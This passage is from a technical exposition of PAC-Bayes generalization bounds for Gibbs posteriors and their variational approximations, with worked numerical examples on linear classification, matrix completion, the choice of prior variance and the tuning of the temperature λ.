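B_λ(F) = inf over ρ in F of { ∫ R dρ + (2/λ)[f(λ, n) + K(ρ, π) + log(2/ε)] }.

With the true risk in place of the training error and λ/2 in place of λ, the same identity gives

∫ R dρ + (2/λ) K(ρ, π) = −(2/λ) log ∫ exp(−λR/2) dπ + (2/λ) K(ρ, π_{λ/2}),

where π_{λ/2} is the population Gibbs measure. The last term is zero at ρ = π_{λ/2}, but over F its smallest value remains:

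B_λ(F) = B_λ(all distributions) + (2/λ) inf over ρ in F of K(ρ, π_{λ/2}).

This term does not depend on the data, which makes it useful for finding rates. Suppose the bound for the Gibbs posterior exceeds R̄ by at most s_n. If F contains a distribution whose divergence from π_{λ/2} is at most a constant times λs_n, then the bound for the variational approximation has the same rate. The divergence can therefore grow with n if λs_n does.

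Both equations compare upper bounds, and the risks themselves can be in the opposite order. This happens with the three classifiers from the first section when F contains only their point masses, which have finite divergence from the prior because the prior is on a finite set. At λ = 10, the member of F closest to the Gibbs posterior is the point mass on the first classifier. By the figures in the previous section, its bound is 0.067 higher than the Gibbs posterior's, and this difference equals K(ρ̃_λ, ρ̂_λ)/λ. But its true risk is 0.14, slightly below the Gibbs posterior's integrated risk of 0.147.

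Alquier and colleagues compared variational approximations with the exact Gibbs posterior, which they represented using sequential Monte Carlo sampling, on seven standard classification datasets. The full-covariance approximation had a lower test error than the sampler on four datasets, the same error on two and a higher error on one, but most of these differences were small. The diagonal approximation was far worse on several datasets. On one breast-cancer dataset it misclassified 35.1% of test cases, while both other methods misclassified 1.1%. The diagonal family may be too small for these problems, or the optimiser may have stopped at a poor solution, and the test errors alone are not enough to tell which.

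### A rate for linear classification

To obtain a rate, we need a member of F with both low risk and moderate divergence from the prior. Alquier and colleagues construct one for linear classifiers, which predict label 1 when ⟨θ, x⟩ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. They use the 0-1 loss and the prior N(0, ϑ²I).

They assume that classifiers with nearly the same direction rarely disagree. For all θ and θ′ of length 1,

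P(⟨X, θ⟩⟨X, θ′⟩ < 0) ≤ c ‖θ − θ′‖.

If the direction of X is uniform, the probability of disagreement is the angle between θ and θ′ divided by 180 degrees, and the condition holds with c = 1/2. It can fail if X often falls on or very near a particular hyperplane through the origin, since a tiny rotation of the classifier may then change many predictions. Catoni's bounds for the Gibbs posterior do not need this assumption, but a Gaussian approximation makes little sense if parameters close to the best one can give very different predictions.

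The length of θ does not affect the predictions, so we can choose a best parameter θ̄ of length 1. The excess risk of θ is at most the probability that θ and θ̄ disagree. The distance from θ/‖θ‖ to θ̄ is at most 2‖θ − θ̄‖, by the triangle inequality, and therefore

R(θ) − R̄ ≤ 2c ‖θ − θ̄‖.

Now take the spherical Gaussian N(θ̄, σ²I). Its mean distance from θ̄ is at most σ√d, so its integrated risk is at most R̄ + 2cσ√d. We insert this and the Gaussian divergence into the oracle inequality. With f(λ, n) = λ²/(2n), the constant that the authors use, the result is

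∫ R dρ̃_λ ≤ R̄ + 2cσ√d + λ/n + (1/λ)[ d log(ϑ²/σ²) + dσ²/ϑ² + 1/ϑ² − d + 2 log(2/ε) ].

A small σ keeps the comparison distribution close to the best classifier but increases its divergence from the prior. The authors choose σ = 1/(2λ), ϑ² = 1/d and λ = √(nd), and later sections explain the last two choices. With these values, and with probability at least 1 − ε,

∫ R dρ̃_λ ≤ R̄ + √(d/n) [1 + log(4n) + 1/(4n)] + [c + (2/√d) log(2/ε)]/√n.

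For d = 10, n = 10,000, c = 1 and ε = 0.05, λ is about 316 and the bound on the excess risk is about 0.40.

| Source of the term | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuations of the training error | √(d/n) | 0.032 |
| Divergence from the prior | √(d/n) log(4n) | 0.335 |
| Width of the comparison Gaussian | c/√n | 0.010 |
| Confidence level | 2 log(2/ε)/√(nd) | 0.023 |
| Total, with the negligible 1/(4n) part | | 0.400 |

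Random guessing between two labels has a risk of 0.5, so this bound guarantees nothing better than guessing if the best linear classifier has a risk of 0.1 or more. Using the sharp constant in Hoeffding's inequality would lower the total only to 0.38, because most of that total comes from the divergence. At the same d, c and ε, an excess-risk bound of 0.10 requires about 250,000 examples. The result is useful mainly for its rate, which is √(d/n) up to a logarithmic factor.

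The proof uses a single spherical Gaussian, which belongs to the spherical, diagonal and full-covariance families, so the same bound holds for all three approximations and for the Gibbs posterior. The bound does not show whether a richer family gives a lower risk.

### Low risk with the wrong uncertainty

A variational approximation can have a good risk bound and still describe the Gibbs posterior poorly. Suppose that, near its minimum, the training error is a quadratic function of two parameters with second-derivative matrix H, and that the prior is almost flat there. The Gibbs posterior is then approximately Gaussian with precision matrix (inverse covariance) λH. If H has ones on the diagonal and 0.99 off it, the training error rises steeply when both parameters increase together and hardly changes when one increases and the other decreases by the same amount.

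The best mean-field fit has the same mean as the target. If its variances are v_1 and v_2, its divergence from the target is

½ [ λ(v_1 + v_2) − 2 − log(v_1 v_2) − log det(λH) ].

Setting the derivatives to zero gives v_1 = v_2 = 1/λ. The divergence is then −½ log det H = −½ log(1 − 0.99²), or 1.96 nats. It does not depend on λ, because the covariances of the target and the fit both scale as 1/λ. The increase in the empirical bound is 1.96/λ, which is about 0.02 at λ = 100 and 0.0002 at λ = 10,000.

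| | Gibbs posterior | Mean-field fit |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each parameter | 50.3/λ | 1/λ |
| Variance along the steep direction | 0.50/λ | 1/λ |
| Variance along the flat direction | 100/λ | 1/λ |
| Mean training error above the minimum | 1/λ | 1/λ |

The mean-field fit understates the variance of each parameter by a factor of about 50, however large λ is. Its nominal 95% interval for each parameter contains only about 22% of the Gibbs posterior's marginal mass. The average training error is still the same for both distributions, because the fit is too wide in the steep direction and far too narrow in the flat one, and these effects cancel exactly. If the true risk has the same matrix H, the integrated risks are also equal, so here the approximation raises the bound without raising the risk.

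In this two-parameter example, the divergence is half the logarithm of the factor by which the fit understates the variances. Understating them 500,000-fold would give a divergence of only 6.6 nats. With many such pairs of parameters, the divergences add up to 0.98 nats per parameter when the off-diagonal entry is 0.99. The bound then increases by a term of order d/λ, which is still smaller than the Gibbs posterior's existing complexity term of order (d/λ) log λ. This helps explain why restricting the family so often leaves the rate unchanged.

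Yang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2017) describe the same pattern for Bayesian posteriors in *α-Variational Inference with Statistical Guarantees*. Variational covariances are typically "too small", and the approximation may not converge to the true posterior even though it concentrates around the true parameter at the optimal rate. A risk bound is therefore no evidence that the variational distribution gives reliable error bars, so a learner who needs them has to check them separately.

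### Matrix completion

We can use the second exact cost to prove a result about an approximation even when nobody has analysed the Gibbs posterior. In matrix completion, the task is to fill in a large matrix, such as a table of film ratings, from noisy observations of some of its entries. Alquier and colleagues consider an m_1 × m_2 matrix of rank r, written as UVᵀ, with a Gaussian prior on the entries of U and V and a random prior variance for each column. Their mean-field family makes the rows of U and V independent. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 has a million entries, but two factors with five columns each have only r(m_1 + m_2) = 10,000 entries in total.

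The authors bound the smallest divergence between this family and the population Gibbs measure π_β. For any ρ,

K(ρ, π_β) ≤ β ∫ (R − R̄) dρ + K(ρ, π),

because the missing term, log ∫ exp(−β(R − R̄)) dπ, is never positive. They then choose a ρ that is concentrated in small boxes around the entries of the true U and V, with a width of about 1/√β. The boxes are independent, so this ρ fits the mean-field structure. For a suitable prior, its divergence from π_β is of order r(m_1 + m_2), up to logarithms.

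If λ can be of order n, as in the bounds with fast rates, the approximation adds a term of order r(m_1 + m_2)/n, again up to logarithms. No method can have a better worst-case rate than r(m_1 + m_2)/n in this problem. But the theorem bounds only the added term, and in 2016 there was no proof that the Gibbs posterior with this prior reaches the optimal rate. The theorem therefore showed only that if a PAC-Bayes bound gives the Gibbs posterior this rate, the variational approximation has it too.

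### Tempered likelihoods

The bounds so far require a bounded loss or a prior with light tails, which often excludes the log loss. Alquier and Ridgway (2017), in *Concentration of tempered posteriors and of their variational approximations*, avoid this restriction by raising the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1. This gives the tempered posterior of the first section, with λ = αn. They first assume the model is correct, meaning the data come from P_{θ_0} for some θ_0 in Θ.

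They measure error with the Rényi divergence, defined for densities p and q as

D_α(P, Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log ∫ p^α q^(1−α).

Let L_n(θ) = Σ log[p_{θ_0}(Z_i)/p_θ(Z_i)] be the log-likelihood ratio against the true parameter. The definition of D_α and the independence of the data give

E exp( −αL_n(θ) + n(1 − α) D_α(P_θ, P_{θ_0}) ) = 1.

This equation replaces the Hoeffding step. It needs no bound on the loss and has no fluctuation term. The next steps are as before: average over the prior and apply the Donsker-Varadhan formula. Markov's inequality would then give a bound that holds with high probability, and Jensen's inequality gives one on average over training sets:

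When ρ̃_λ is the variational approximation of a tempered posterior within a family F, its expected Rényi divergence from the true distribution P_{θ_0} satisfies E ∫ D_α(P_θ, P_{θ_0}) dρ̃_λ ≤ inf over ρ in F of { (α/(1 − α)) ∫ K(P_{θ_0}, P_θ) dρ + K(ρ, π)/(n(1 − α)) }, where 0 < α < 1, K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, π is the prior and n is the sample size. This bound can be larger than the corresponding one for the exact tempered posterior, because the infimum is taken only over F instead of over all distributions.

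The right side leads to a simple condition on the family. Suppose F contains a distribution ρ_n with

∫ K(P_{θ_0}, P_θ) dρ_n ≤ s_n and K(ρ_n, π) ≤ n s_n.

Then the expected error is at most s_n(1 + α)/(1 − α). If F contains all distributions, we can take ρ_n to be the prior restricted to parameters close to θ_0. The second requirement then means that this neighbourhood must have prior mass of at least exp(−n s_n), a standard condition in the theory of Bayesian posteriors. If F is smaller, it usually doesn't contain the restricted prior, and another distribution in F has to meet both requirements.

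For models whose log-likelihood changes at most linearly with θ, such as logistic regression, spherical Gaussians are enough and give a rate of d/n up to a logarithmic factor. With d = 10, n = 10,000, ϑ = 1, inputs on the unit sphere and a θ_0 of length 1, s_n is about 0.01 and the bound at α = 1/2 is about 0.03. This bound is not directly comparable with the 0.40 for linear classification, because it measures the error of a probability model and assumes that the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the bound has an extra term, α/(1 − α) times the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution to the model, so it is informative only when the model is nearly right.

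Alquier and Ridgway also return to matrix completion, for Gaussian noise of known variance. They prove, without relying on any unproved condition, that the mean-field approximation of the tempered posterior has an error of order r(m_1 + m_2)/n, up to logarithms. If the entries lie in a known range and the learner clips the predictions to that range, this result bounds the average squared error per entry. The proof needs a prior that strongly favours small entries. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 100,000 observations and ten columns in U and V, the explicit value they give for one prior parameter is of order 10⁻⁵⁵. They do not claim this value is the best, and for practical use they cite a recommendation to choose the parameter by cross-validation.

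Yang and colleagues extend the analysis to models with latent variables, such as the unknown cluster of each observation in a mixture model. The variational family then usually treats the latent variables as independent of the parameters. This replaces the log-likelihood with a lower bound, and the average gap between the two adds to the risk bound. They still obtain optimal rates for estimates based on the approximation in several common models, including Gaussian mixtures and latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model.

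### Ordinary posteriors

The factor (1 + α)/(1 − α) is 3 at α = 1/2, 199 at α = 0.99, and infinite at α = 1, which gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. It is infinite there because the term with D_α disappears from the exponential equation, which then contains no information about how far P_θ is from the truth.

Zhang and Gao (2017), in *Convergence Rates of Variational Posterior Distributions*, treat α = 1 with additional assumptions. The prior must put enough mass near the truth, as before. There must also be statistical tests that distinguish the true distribution from distant ones with exponentially small error probabilities, at least on a set that contains almost all the prior mass. Under these conditions the error is at most a constant times

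s_n + (1/n) inf over ρ in F of E K(ρ, posterior),

where s_n is the rate for the exact posterior. The second term corresponds to the first exact cost above, with λ = n, averaged over training sets.

For a mean-field family and a prior with independent coordinates, Zhang and Gao show that the second term is no larger in order than the first if the parameters near the truth include a product set, such as a box, with prior mass at least exp(−Cn s_n) for some constant C. The prior restricted to a product set still has independent coordinates, so it belongs to the family.

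Their sum is never smaller than s_n, but the approximation can still converge faster than the exact posterior, as Zhang and Gao show with an example in which they calculate the actual rates. The data are noisy observations of a long sequence of coefficients, and the prior allows the later coefficients to be larger than they really are. In one case the squared error of the exact posterior decreases like n^(−1/2). With a variational family that forces all but the first n^(1/5) coefficients almost to zero, it decreases like n^(−4/5). At n = 10,000 this family leaves only about six coefficients free. Setting the others exactly to zero would require point masses, which would have infinite divergence, so Zhang and Gao use extremely narrow Gaussians instead. The restriction corrects a poorly chosen prior, and choosing the right number of coefficients requires knowing how quickly the true ones decay.

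### Robust posteriors

Posteriors based on a likelihood can fail badly when the model is slightly wrong. Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors*, illustrate the problem for maximum likelihood with an example due to Birgé. Each of n observations falls between 0.1 and 0.9 with probability 2/n and is otherwise uniform on [0, 0.1]. The model contains the uniform distributions on [0, θ]. Error is measured by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two densities and lies between 0 and 1. Setting θ = 0.1 fits well, with a squared distance from the truth below 5/(4n). Maximum likelihood instead sets θ to the largest observation, and its expected squared distance stays above 0.38 however large n is.

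The rho-posterior, which Baraud and Birgé introduced in 2020, replaces the log-likelihood ratio with the bounded function (√x − 1)/(√x + 1) of the ratio x = p_{θ′}/p_θ, so a single observation has limited influence. The original version scores each θ by its worst comparison with any competitor θ′, which makes it very hard to compute. Khribch and Alquier replace the worst case with a smooth maximum, (1/λ) log ∫ exp(λ × the average comparison) π(dθ′). The result is a Gibbs posterior with this score in place of r_n. By the Donsker-Varadhan formula, the smooth maximum is an optimum over distributions of θ′, so they restrict the distributions of both θ and θ′ to a tractable family F.

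With λ = n/8 and probability at least 1 − 2ε, their variational approximation satisfies

(1/12) ∫ H² dρ̃_λ ≤ inf over ρ in F of { (26/3) ∫ H² dρ + (32/n) K(ρ, π) } + 16 log(1/ε)/n,

where H² is the squared Hellinger distance between P_θ and the true distribution. If F contains a distribution with an average H² of at most 1/n and a divergence from the prior of at most d log n, the rate is (d/n) log n. The model need not be correct for the inequality to hold, and contaminated data add an error in proportion to the squared distance between the truth and the model.

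The constants are large, however. Multiplying by 12 puts a factor of 104 in front of the model's squared distance from the truth, so the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible value of H², once that squared distance reaches 0.01. Even when the model is correct, the bound is about 3.6 for d = 10 and n = 10,000, and it falls below 1 only when n reaches about 42,000.

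## What the prior variance does

The bound for linear classification in the previous section used a Gaussian prior with variance ϑ² = 1/d in each coordinate. Changing ϑ² has a large effect on that bound but none on the predictions, because a linear classifier under the 0-1 loss depends only on the direction of θ. For the hinge loss, the length of θ matters too, and a wide prior limits how large λ can be.

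### The best variance for a given approximation

For a spherical Gaussian ρ = N(m, σ²I) and the prior N(0, ϑ²I), the Gaussian divergence formula from the previous section becomes

K(ρ, π) = ½ [ (‖m‖² + dσ²)/ϑ² − d + d log(ϑ²/σ²) ].

Its derivative with respect to ϑ² is zero at a single point, which is the minimum:

ϑ*² = σ² + ‖m‖²/d, where K* = (d/2) log(1 + ‖m‖²/(dσ²)).

The best prior variance, ϑ*², is the mean squared coordinate of a vector drawn from ρ. In the linear classification example, ‖m‖ = 1 and σ is tiny, so ϑ*² is almost exactly 1/d, the value that Alquier and colleagues chose. The appendix of *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), a paper on training neural networks, derives the same optimum for a prior with any centre, replacing ‖m‖ with the distance from m to that centre.

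If the actual variance is t times the best one, substitution gives

K = K* + (d/2)(1/t − 1 + log t).

For small t the term 1/t dominates, and for large t only the logarithm grows. The table shows this for d = 10, ‖m‖ = 1, σ² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and λ = 316, the values from the linear classification example. The last column is 2K/λ, the contribution of the divergence to the oracle inequality.

| Prior variance ϑ² | Part of 2K due to the mean, ‖m‖²/ϑ² | Rest of 2K | 2K/λ |
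|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 49.9 | 3.32 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 72.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 96.0 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 119.0 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 165.0 | 0.52 |

A variance ten times too small increases the contribution more than one a thousand times too large. The contribution doubles from its minimum of 0.34 when the variance is about 14 times too small or about 100,000 times too large. A learner who is unsure of the scale should therefore prefer a wide prior, as long as the loss is bounded.

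### Linear classifiers under the 0-1 loss

For linear classifiers without an intercept, the length of θ does not affect the predictions, so r_n(aθ) = r_n(θ) and R(aθ) = R(θ) for every a > 0.

Write θ = ϑz. Under the prior, z has the standard Gaussian distribution N(0, I) whatever the value of ϑ. Under the Gibbs posterior, its density with respect to N(0, I) is proportional to

exp(−λ r_n(ϑz)) = exp(−λ r_n(z)),

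which does not contain ϑ. The integrated risk is the average of R(ϑz) = R(z) under this distribution, so it does not depend on ϑ either. The same substitution shows that ϑ drops out of the free energy, and therefore out of the certificate for the Gibbs posterior.

The result extends to the spherical, diagonal and full-covariance Gaussian approximations. Multiplying every draw from both ρ and the prior by a changes neither the divergence between them nor the training error, and rescaling a member of any of the three families gives another member of that family. The best approximation for a prior with standard deviation aϑ is therefore the best one for ϑ, rescaled by a, and it makes the same predictions. A numerical optimiser may still behave differently at different scales, for example if its starting point or step size does not change with ϑ.

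The published bounds of Alquier and colleagues nevertheless contain ϑ, and in one corollary they leave it free and suggest minimising over it. The bounds depend on ϑ because the proof compares the Gibbs posterior with a Gaussian centred on a best parameter of length 1. Any other length would work equally well. At ϑ² = 100, multiplying both the mean and the standard deviation of the comparison Gaussian by √1000, about 31.6, leaves its risk unchanged and reduces 2K/λ from 0.52 back to 0.34. The same adjustment works in every row of the table. So ϑ² = 1/d is the variance for which length 1 is the right choice of comparison parameter, and it is no better for prediction than any other variance.

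For the same reason, a learner can tune ϑ on the training data here without a correction. Multiplying ϑ by a has the same effect on the divergence as dividing the draws from ρ by a, and the empirical bound already holds for every ρ simultaneously.

Even at the best ϑ, part of the divergence comes from the length of θ, which the classifier does not use. The divergence is the sum of a term for the direction of θ and a term for its length given the direction. In the example, the direction contributes about 48.5 of the 53.0 nats and the length the other 4.5. The length term is zero for the Gibbs posterior, because the length has the same distribution under it as under the prior.

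The overall scale of the prior is irrelevant, but giving one coordinate a larger variance than another favours some directions over others, as does changing the units of one input. Alquier and colleagues centre and scale the inputs before fitting. If the model has an intercept, the overall scale remains irrelevant when the intercept's prior standard deviation changes in proportion to ϑ, but not when it stays fixed.

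Neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, have a similar redundancy at each hidden unit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon et al., 2025) illustrates it with the network w_2 max(w_1x, 0). Multiplying w_1 by any a > 0 and dividing w_2 by a leaves the function unchanged. If the prior variance is 1 and the posterior has mean 1 and variance 1 for each weight, the divergence is 1 nat. Rescaling the posterior with a = 10 increases the divergence to 99 nats.

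Rouchouse and colleagues prove that rescaling the posterior alone can reduce the divergence by exactly as much as rescaling the prior alone or rescaling both. They also give an algorithm that finds the best rescaling when the prior is a centred Gaussian. In their experiments on image classifiers, this rescaling typically cut the divergence to about a quarter of its original value and halved the bound. Ideally, the bound would use the divergence between the distributions over functions, which is never larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights, but the divergence over functions is intractable.

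### How a proof can exaggerate the cost of a wide prior

The comparison distribution can also be misleading when the loss does depend on the length of θ. Alquier considers a loss between 0 and C whose values at any two parameters differ by at most L times the distance between them. The comparison Gaussian has standard deviation ϑ/√n and gives a bound containing the term Lϑ√(d/n), which is proportional to ϑ.

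With L = C = 1, d = 10, n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and comparison parameters of length at most 1, the remainder is about 0.06 at ϑ² = 0.1 and 0.37 at ϑ² = 100. These figures assume that the comparison Gaussian widens with the prior, but it doesn't have to. If its standard deviation stays at 0.003, its value at ϑ² = 0.1, the remainder at ϑ² = 100 is only about 0.07. Alquier notes that one could minimise over this width instead of fixing it.

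### The hinge loss

With the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩), the prior variance changes the predictor itself. The Gibbs posterior density is highest where

r_n(θ) + ‖θ‖²/(2λϑ²)

is smallest, so a small ϑ pulls the parameters towards zero. A large ϑ instead limits λ through the Hoeffding assumption, as we saw when deriving the bounds.

Suppose the inputs have length at most b. For a given θ the hinge loss lies between 0 and 1 + b‖θ‖, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

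E exp(λ[R(θ) − r_n(θ)]) ≤ exp(λ²(1 + b‖θ‖)²/(8n)) ≤ exp(λ²/(4n) + λ²b²‖θ‖²/(4n)).

The second step uses (1 + u)² ≤ 2 + 2u². To average over the prior, we need the integral of exp(sθ_i²) for a Gaussian coordinate with variance ϑ². It equals (1 − 2sϑ²)^(−1/2) when 2sϑ² < 1 and is infinite otherwise. Here s = λ²b²/(4n), and the d coordinates contribute one such factor each. The Hoeffding assumption therefore holds with

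f(λ, n) = λ²/(4n) − (d/2) log(1 − ϑ²λ²b²/(2n)), provided that λϑb < √(2n).

For n = 10,000 and b = 1, the constraint allows λ up to about 447 at ϑ² = 0.1, 141 at ϑ² = 1 and only 14 at ϑ² = 100. The advice to prefer a wide prior fails here, because each nat of divergence adds more to the bound when λ is low.

The published lemma of Alquier and colleagues multiplies the logarithm by 1/2, but the d factors give d/2. They later choose λ = √n/(ϑb) and ϑ² = 1/d, which make the argument of the logarithm 1/2. With the corrected coefficient, the logarithm adds b log 2 · √(d/n) to the oracle inequality, so the rate is still √(d/n) up to logarithms. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and b = 1, this is 0.022, compared with 0.0022 under the published coefficient.

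A second slip in the lemma has a larger effect. The lemma assumes a bound on each coordinate of the input, but its proof needs a bound on the input's length. If every coordinate is at most b in absolute value, the length can be as large as b√d, so the largest permitted λ falls by a factor of √d. With ϑ² = 1/d, the derivation then gives a remainder of order d/√n, up to logarithms.

When ϑ is fixed, the constraint also rules out λ proportional to n, which the faster rates require. With λ = κn, the exponent in Hoeffding's bound contains κ²nb²‖θ‖²/4, but the Gaussian prior density decays only like exp(−‖θ‖²/(2ϑ²)), so the integral over θ diverges once n is large enough.

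Shrinking the prior as n grows does not solve the problem. The constraint requires 1/ϑ² > λ²b²/(2n), so the mean of the comparison distribution adds at least

‖m‖²/(λϑ²) > λb²‖m‖²/(2n)

to the oracle inequality. For λ = n this is b²‖m‖²/2, however large the sample.

The Gibbs posterior is well defined for every λ because the hinge loss is never negative. The constraint on λ comes from combining Hoeffding's inequality with a Gaussian prior. Restricting the prior to parameters of length at most B removes this constraint, since the loss is then at most 1 + bB. The approximating family must be restricted to the same ball, because an ordinary Gaussian puts some mass outside it and so has infinite divergence from this prior.

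### Paying for a choice of variance

The best prior variance depends on the training data through m and σ, so a learner cannot simply substitute it into the bound except in scale-invariant cases.

One remedy is to fix a list of candidate variances in advance and give the j-th candidate a weight p_j, with weights that sum to 1. Let π_j be the Gaussian prior with the j-th variance, and use the mixture π = Σ p_j π_j as the actual prior. The density of π is at least p_j times that of π_j, so

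K(ρ, π) ≤ K(ρ, π_j) + log(1/p_j) for every j and every ρ.

The learner may then pick whichever j gives the smallest right-hand side. A union bound over the candidates adds the same penalty. For J equally weighted candidates, this penalty is log J, as *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) points out. That paper allows any variance that a computer can store as a 32-bit number, which adds at most 22.2 nats per variance.

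A much coarser list is often enough. The 21 powers of two from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2¹⁰ cover variances from about 0.001 to 1,000. Choosing among them adds log 21, or about 3.0 nats. The nearest value is within a factor of √2 of the best variance, and for d = 10 this mismatch adds at most 0.34 nats. Together, these 3.4 nats raise the certificate by 0.011 at λ = 316. In the earlier example, fixing ϑ² = 0.001 would have added 472 nats compared with the best choice.

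The mismatch grows with the number of parameters d, so large models need a finer grid. If neighbouring variances differ by a factor of e^h with h small, the mismatch is at most about dh²/16. A spacing of h = 1/√d therefore keeps it below a tenth of a nat. With a million parameters, covering the same range takes about 14,000 candidates, which adds 9.5 nats to the complexity term.

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) follows an earlier method of Langford and Caruana and takes the prior variance from an infinite grid. The grid's variances are 0.1 · e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, with weights 6/(π²j²), where π ≈ 3.14. Dziugaite and Roy treat the variance as continuous during optimisation and round it to the grid before computing the final bound. At their starting variance of e⁻⁶, choosing from the grid adds about 12.3 nats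 to the divergence term, while the divergences in their experiments exceed 5,000.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* also uses an infinite grid, with a largest variance high enough to cover every case in which the bound is below 1. Its spacing, h = 1/d, is finer than the calculation above requires. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) repeats the argument.

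### Hyperpriors

A hyperprior is a probability distribution over the prior variance. Averaging the Gaussian prior over it gives a single prior with heavier tails, which the learner again fixes before seeing the data. For matrix completion, Alquier and colleagues use inverse-gamma hyperpriors, which are conjugate for the variance of a Gaussian.

We can see how well this adapts by using an inverse-gamma hyperprior with both parameters equal to 1 and keeping d = 10 and σ² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

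| Length of m | Divergence at the best variance | With the hyperprior | With ϑ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 105.8 | 5,060 |

The hyperprior stays within 7 nats of the optimum in both rows, although it contains no information about the length of m.

*Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) uses a hyperprior to set each network layer's prior variance after training, and makes it equal to the posterior variance. The terms that compare the two variances then vanish, which leaves a divergence of ‖m‖²/(2σ²). For a given σ, the formula at the start of this section gives a larger optimal prior variance, σ² + ‖m‖²/d. The difference is small if σ² is much larger than ‖m‖²/d, but in the example with ‖m‖ = 1, equal variances would give a divergence of 200,000 nats instead of 53.

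### Fitting the prior on held-out data

The learner can also split the sample, choose the prior using the first part and evaluate the bound on the second. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) explains that the prior only has to be independent of the data used to compute the bound's empirical risk. The size of the second part then replaces n in the bound. The posterior can still depend on the whole sample because, given the first part, the prior is fixed and the bound holds simultaneously for all posteriors.

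Reserving data loosens the bound considerably when only a single variance has to be chosen. At the best λ, the bound on the gap between the integrated risk and the training error is √((K + log(1/ε))/(2n)), so reserving a tenth of the data has the same effect as raising K + log(1/ε) by a ninth. In the example with K = 53.0 and ε = 0.05, that is an increase of 6.2 nats, compared with at most 3.4 for the grid of powers of two.

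Held-out data are more useful for choosing the prior's centre than its variance. If they bring the centre to within 0.1 of m, the divergence at the best variance falls from 53 to 30 nats. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023) gets its prior by training a network for one epoch on the held-out data, since trained weights soon move far from any uninformed prior.

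*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) separates the effect of the prior's variance from that of its centre by giving each posterior the prior variance that is best in hindsight. The result is not a valid bound, but it shows how much a better variance could tighten the bound. The improvement was substantial when the prior used no data, but there was little or none at the data split that gave the lowest bound with a fixed variance.

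In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) reserved different amounts of data for learning the prior on six datasets and found that the best share may depend on the dataset. They also obtained promising results by setting aside a small part of the prior's data to validate it.

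## How the temperature is chosen

Like the prior variance, the inverse temperature λ has a best value that depends on the data. For a loss in [0, 1], the empirical bound exceeds the average training error by

λ/(8n) + [K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)]/λ.

The deviation term, λ/(8n), grows with λ, and the complexity term shrinks. For a fixed ρ their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

λ* = √(8n[K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)]) and a gap of √([K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)]/(2n)).

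If λ is t times λ*, the gap is (t + 1/t)/2 times its minimum. A λ that is too large or too small by a factor of two increases the gap by 25%, and a factor of ten makes it about five times as large.

For the Gibbs posterior, K itself changes with λ. The derivative of the free energy −(1/λ) log ∫ exp(−λ r_n) dπ with respect to λ is −K(ρ̂_λ, π)/λ², so the certificate is stationary when

λ² = 8n[K(ρ̂_λ, π) + log(1/ε)].

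This is the same formula as before, but λ now appears on both sides. In a regular model with d parameters, K(ρ̂_λ, π) is about (d/2) log λ, so the solution is roughly 2√(nd log λ), the same as for the oracle inequality. The slow-rate optimum is therefore of order √(nK), or √(nd) up to logarithmic factors.

Alquier and colleagues drop the logarithm and set λ = √(nd), which gives the right rate but an unnecessarily large constant. In the linear classification example, with d = 10 and n = 10,000, this gives λ = 316, and the complexity term is about ten times the deviation term. Raising λ to 1,065 while keeping the same comparison Gaussian lowers the bound on the excess risk from 0.40 to 0.22.

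A λ proportional to n is admissible only when the fluctuations shrink along with the excess risk, a case covered in the next section. Even then, λ/n must be small enough, as *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* notes.

### A grid of temperatures

A learner who tries many values of λ and keeps the smallest bound has to correct for the search, because the bounds for different λ can fail on different training sets. The correction is the same as for the prior variance. Alquier applies a union bound to a finite set Λ of candidates fixed in advance, which replaces log(1/ε) with log(|Λ|/ε), where |Λ| is the number of candidates. The learner can then compute the Gibbs posterior at every λ in Λ and keep the one with the smallest bound.

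The candidate values of λ can be far apart because the gap is flat around its minimum. Langford and Caruana, and later Catoni, used powers of e. The nearest power of e is within a factor of √e of the best λ, so rounding adds at most 13% to the gap. The table gives the increase in the gap for n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and a posterior with a divergence of 53 nats, as in the linear classification example.

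| Choice of λ | Candidates up to n | Added to K, in nats | λ used | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in hindsight (not a valid bound) | | 0 | 2,117 | 0.0529 |
| Whole numbers | 10,000 | 9.2 | 2,284 | 0.0571 |
| Powers of e | 10 | 2.3 | 2,981 | 0.0568 |
| Powers of two | 14 | 2.6 | 2,048 | 0.0542 |
| Bound without λ | | 5.3 | | 0.0554 |

Choosing λ from the powers of two gives a gap within 3% of the one the learner could have had by knowing the best λ in advance. With powers of e, most of the excess comes from rounding λ up from 2,160 to 2,981, not from the union bound.

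The last row is Maurer's tightened form of McAllester's bound, which replaces the two terms in λ with a square root. Its penalty is log(2√n) nats. Alquier points out that a geometric grid is better for large n because its penalty grows only like log log n, but that the bound without λ has smaller constants and can be tighter on small samples.

### Two roles of λ

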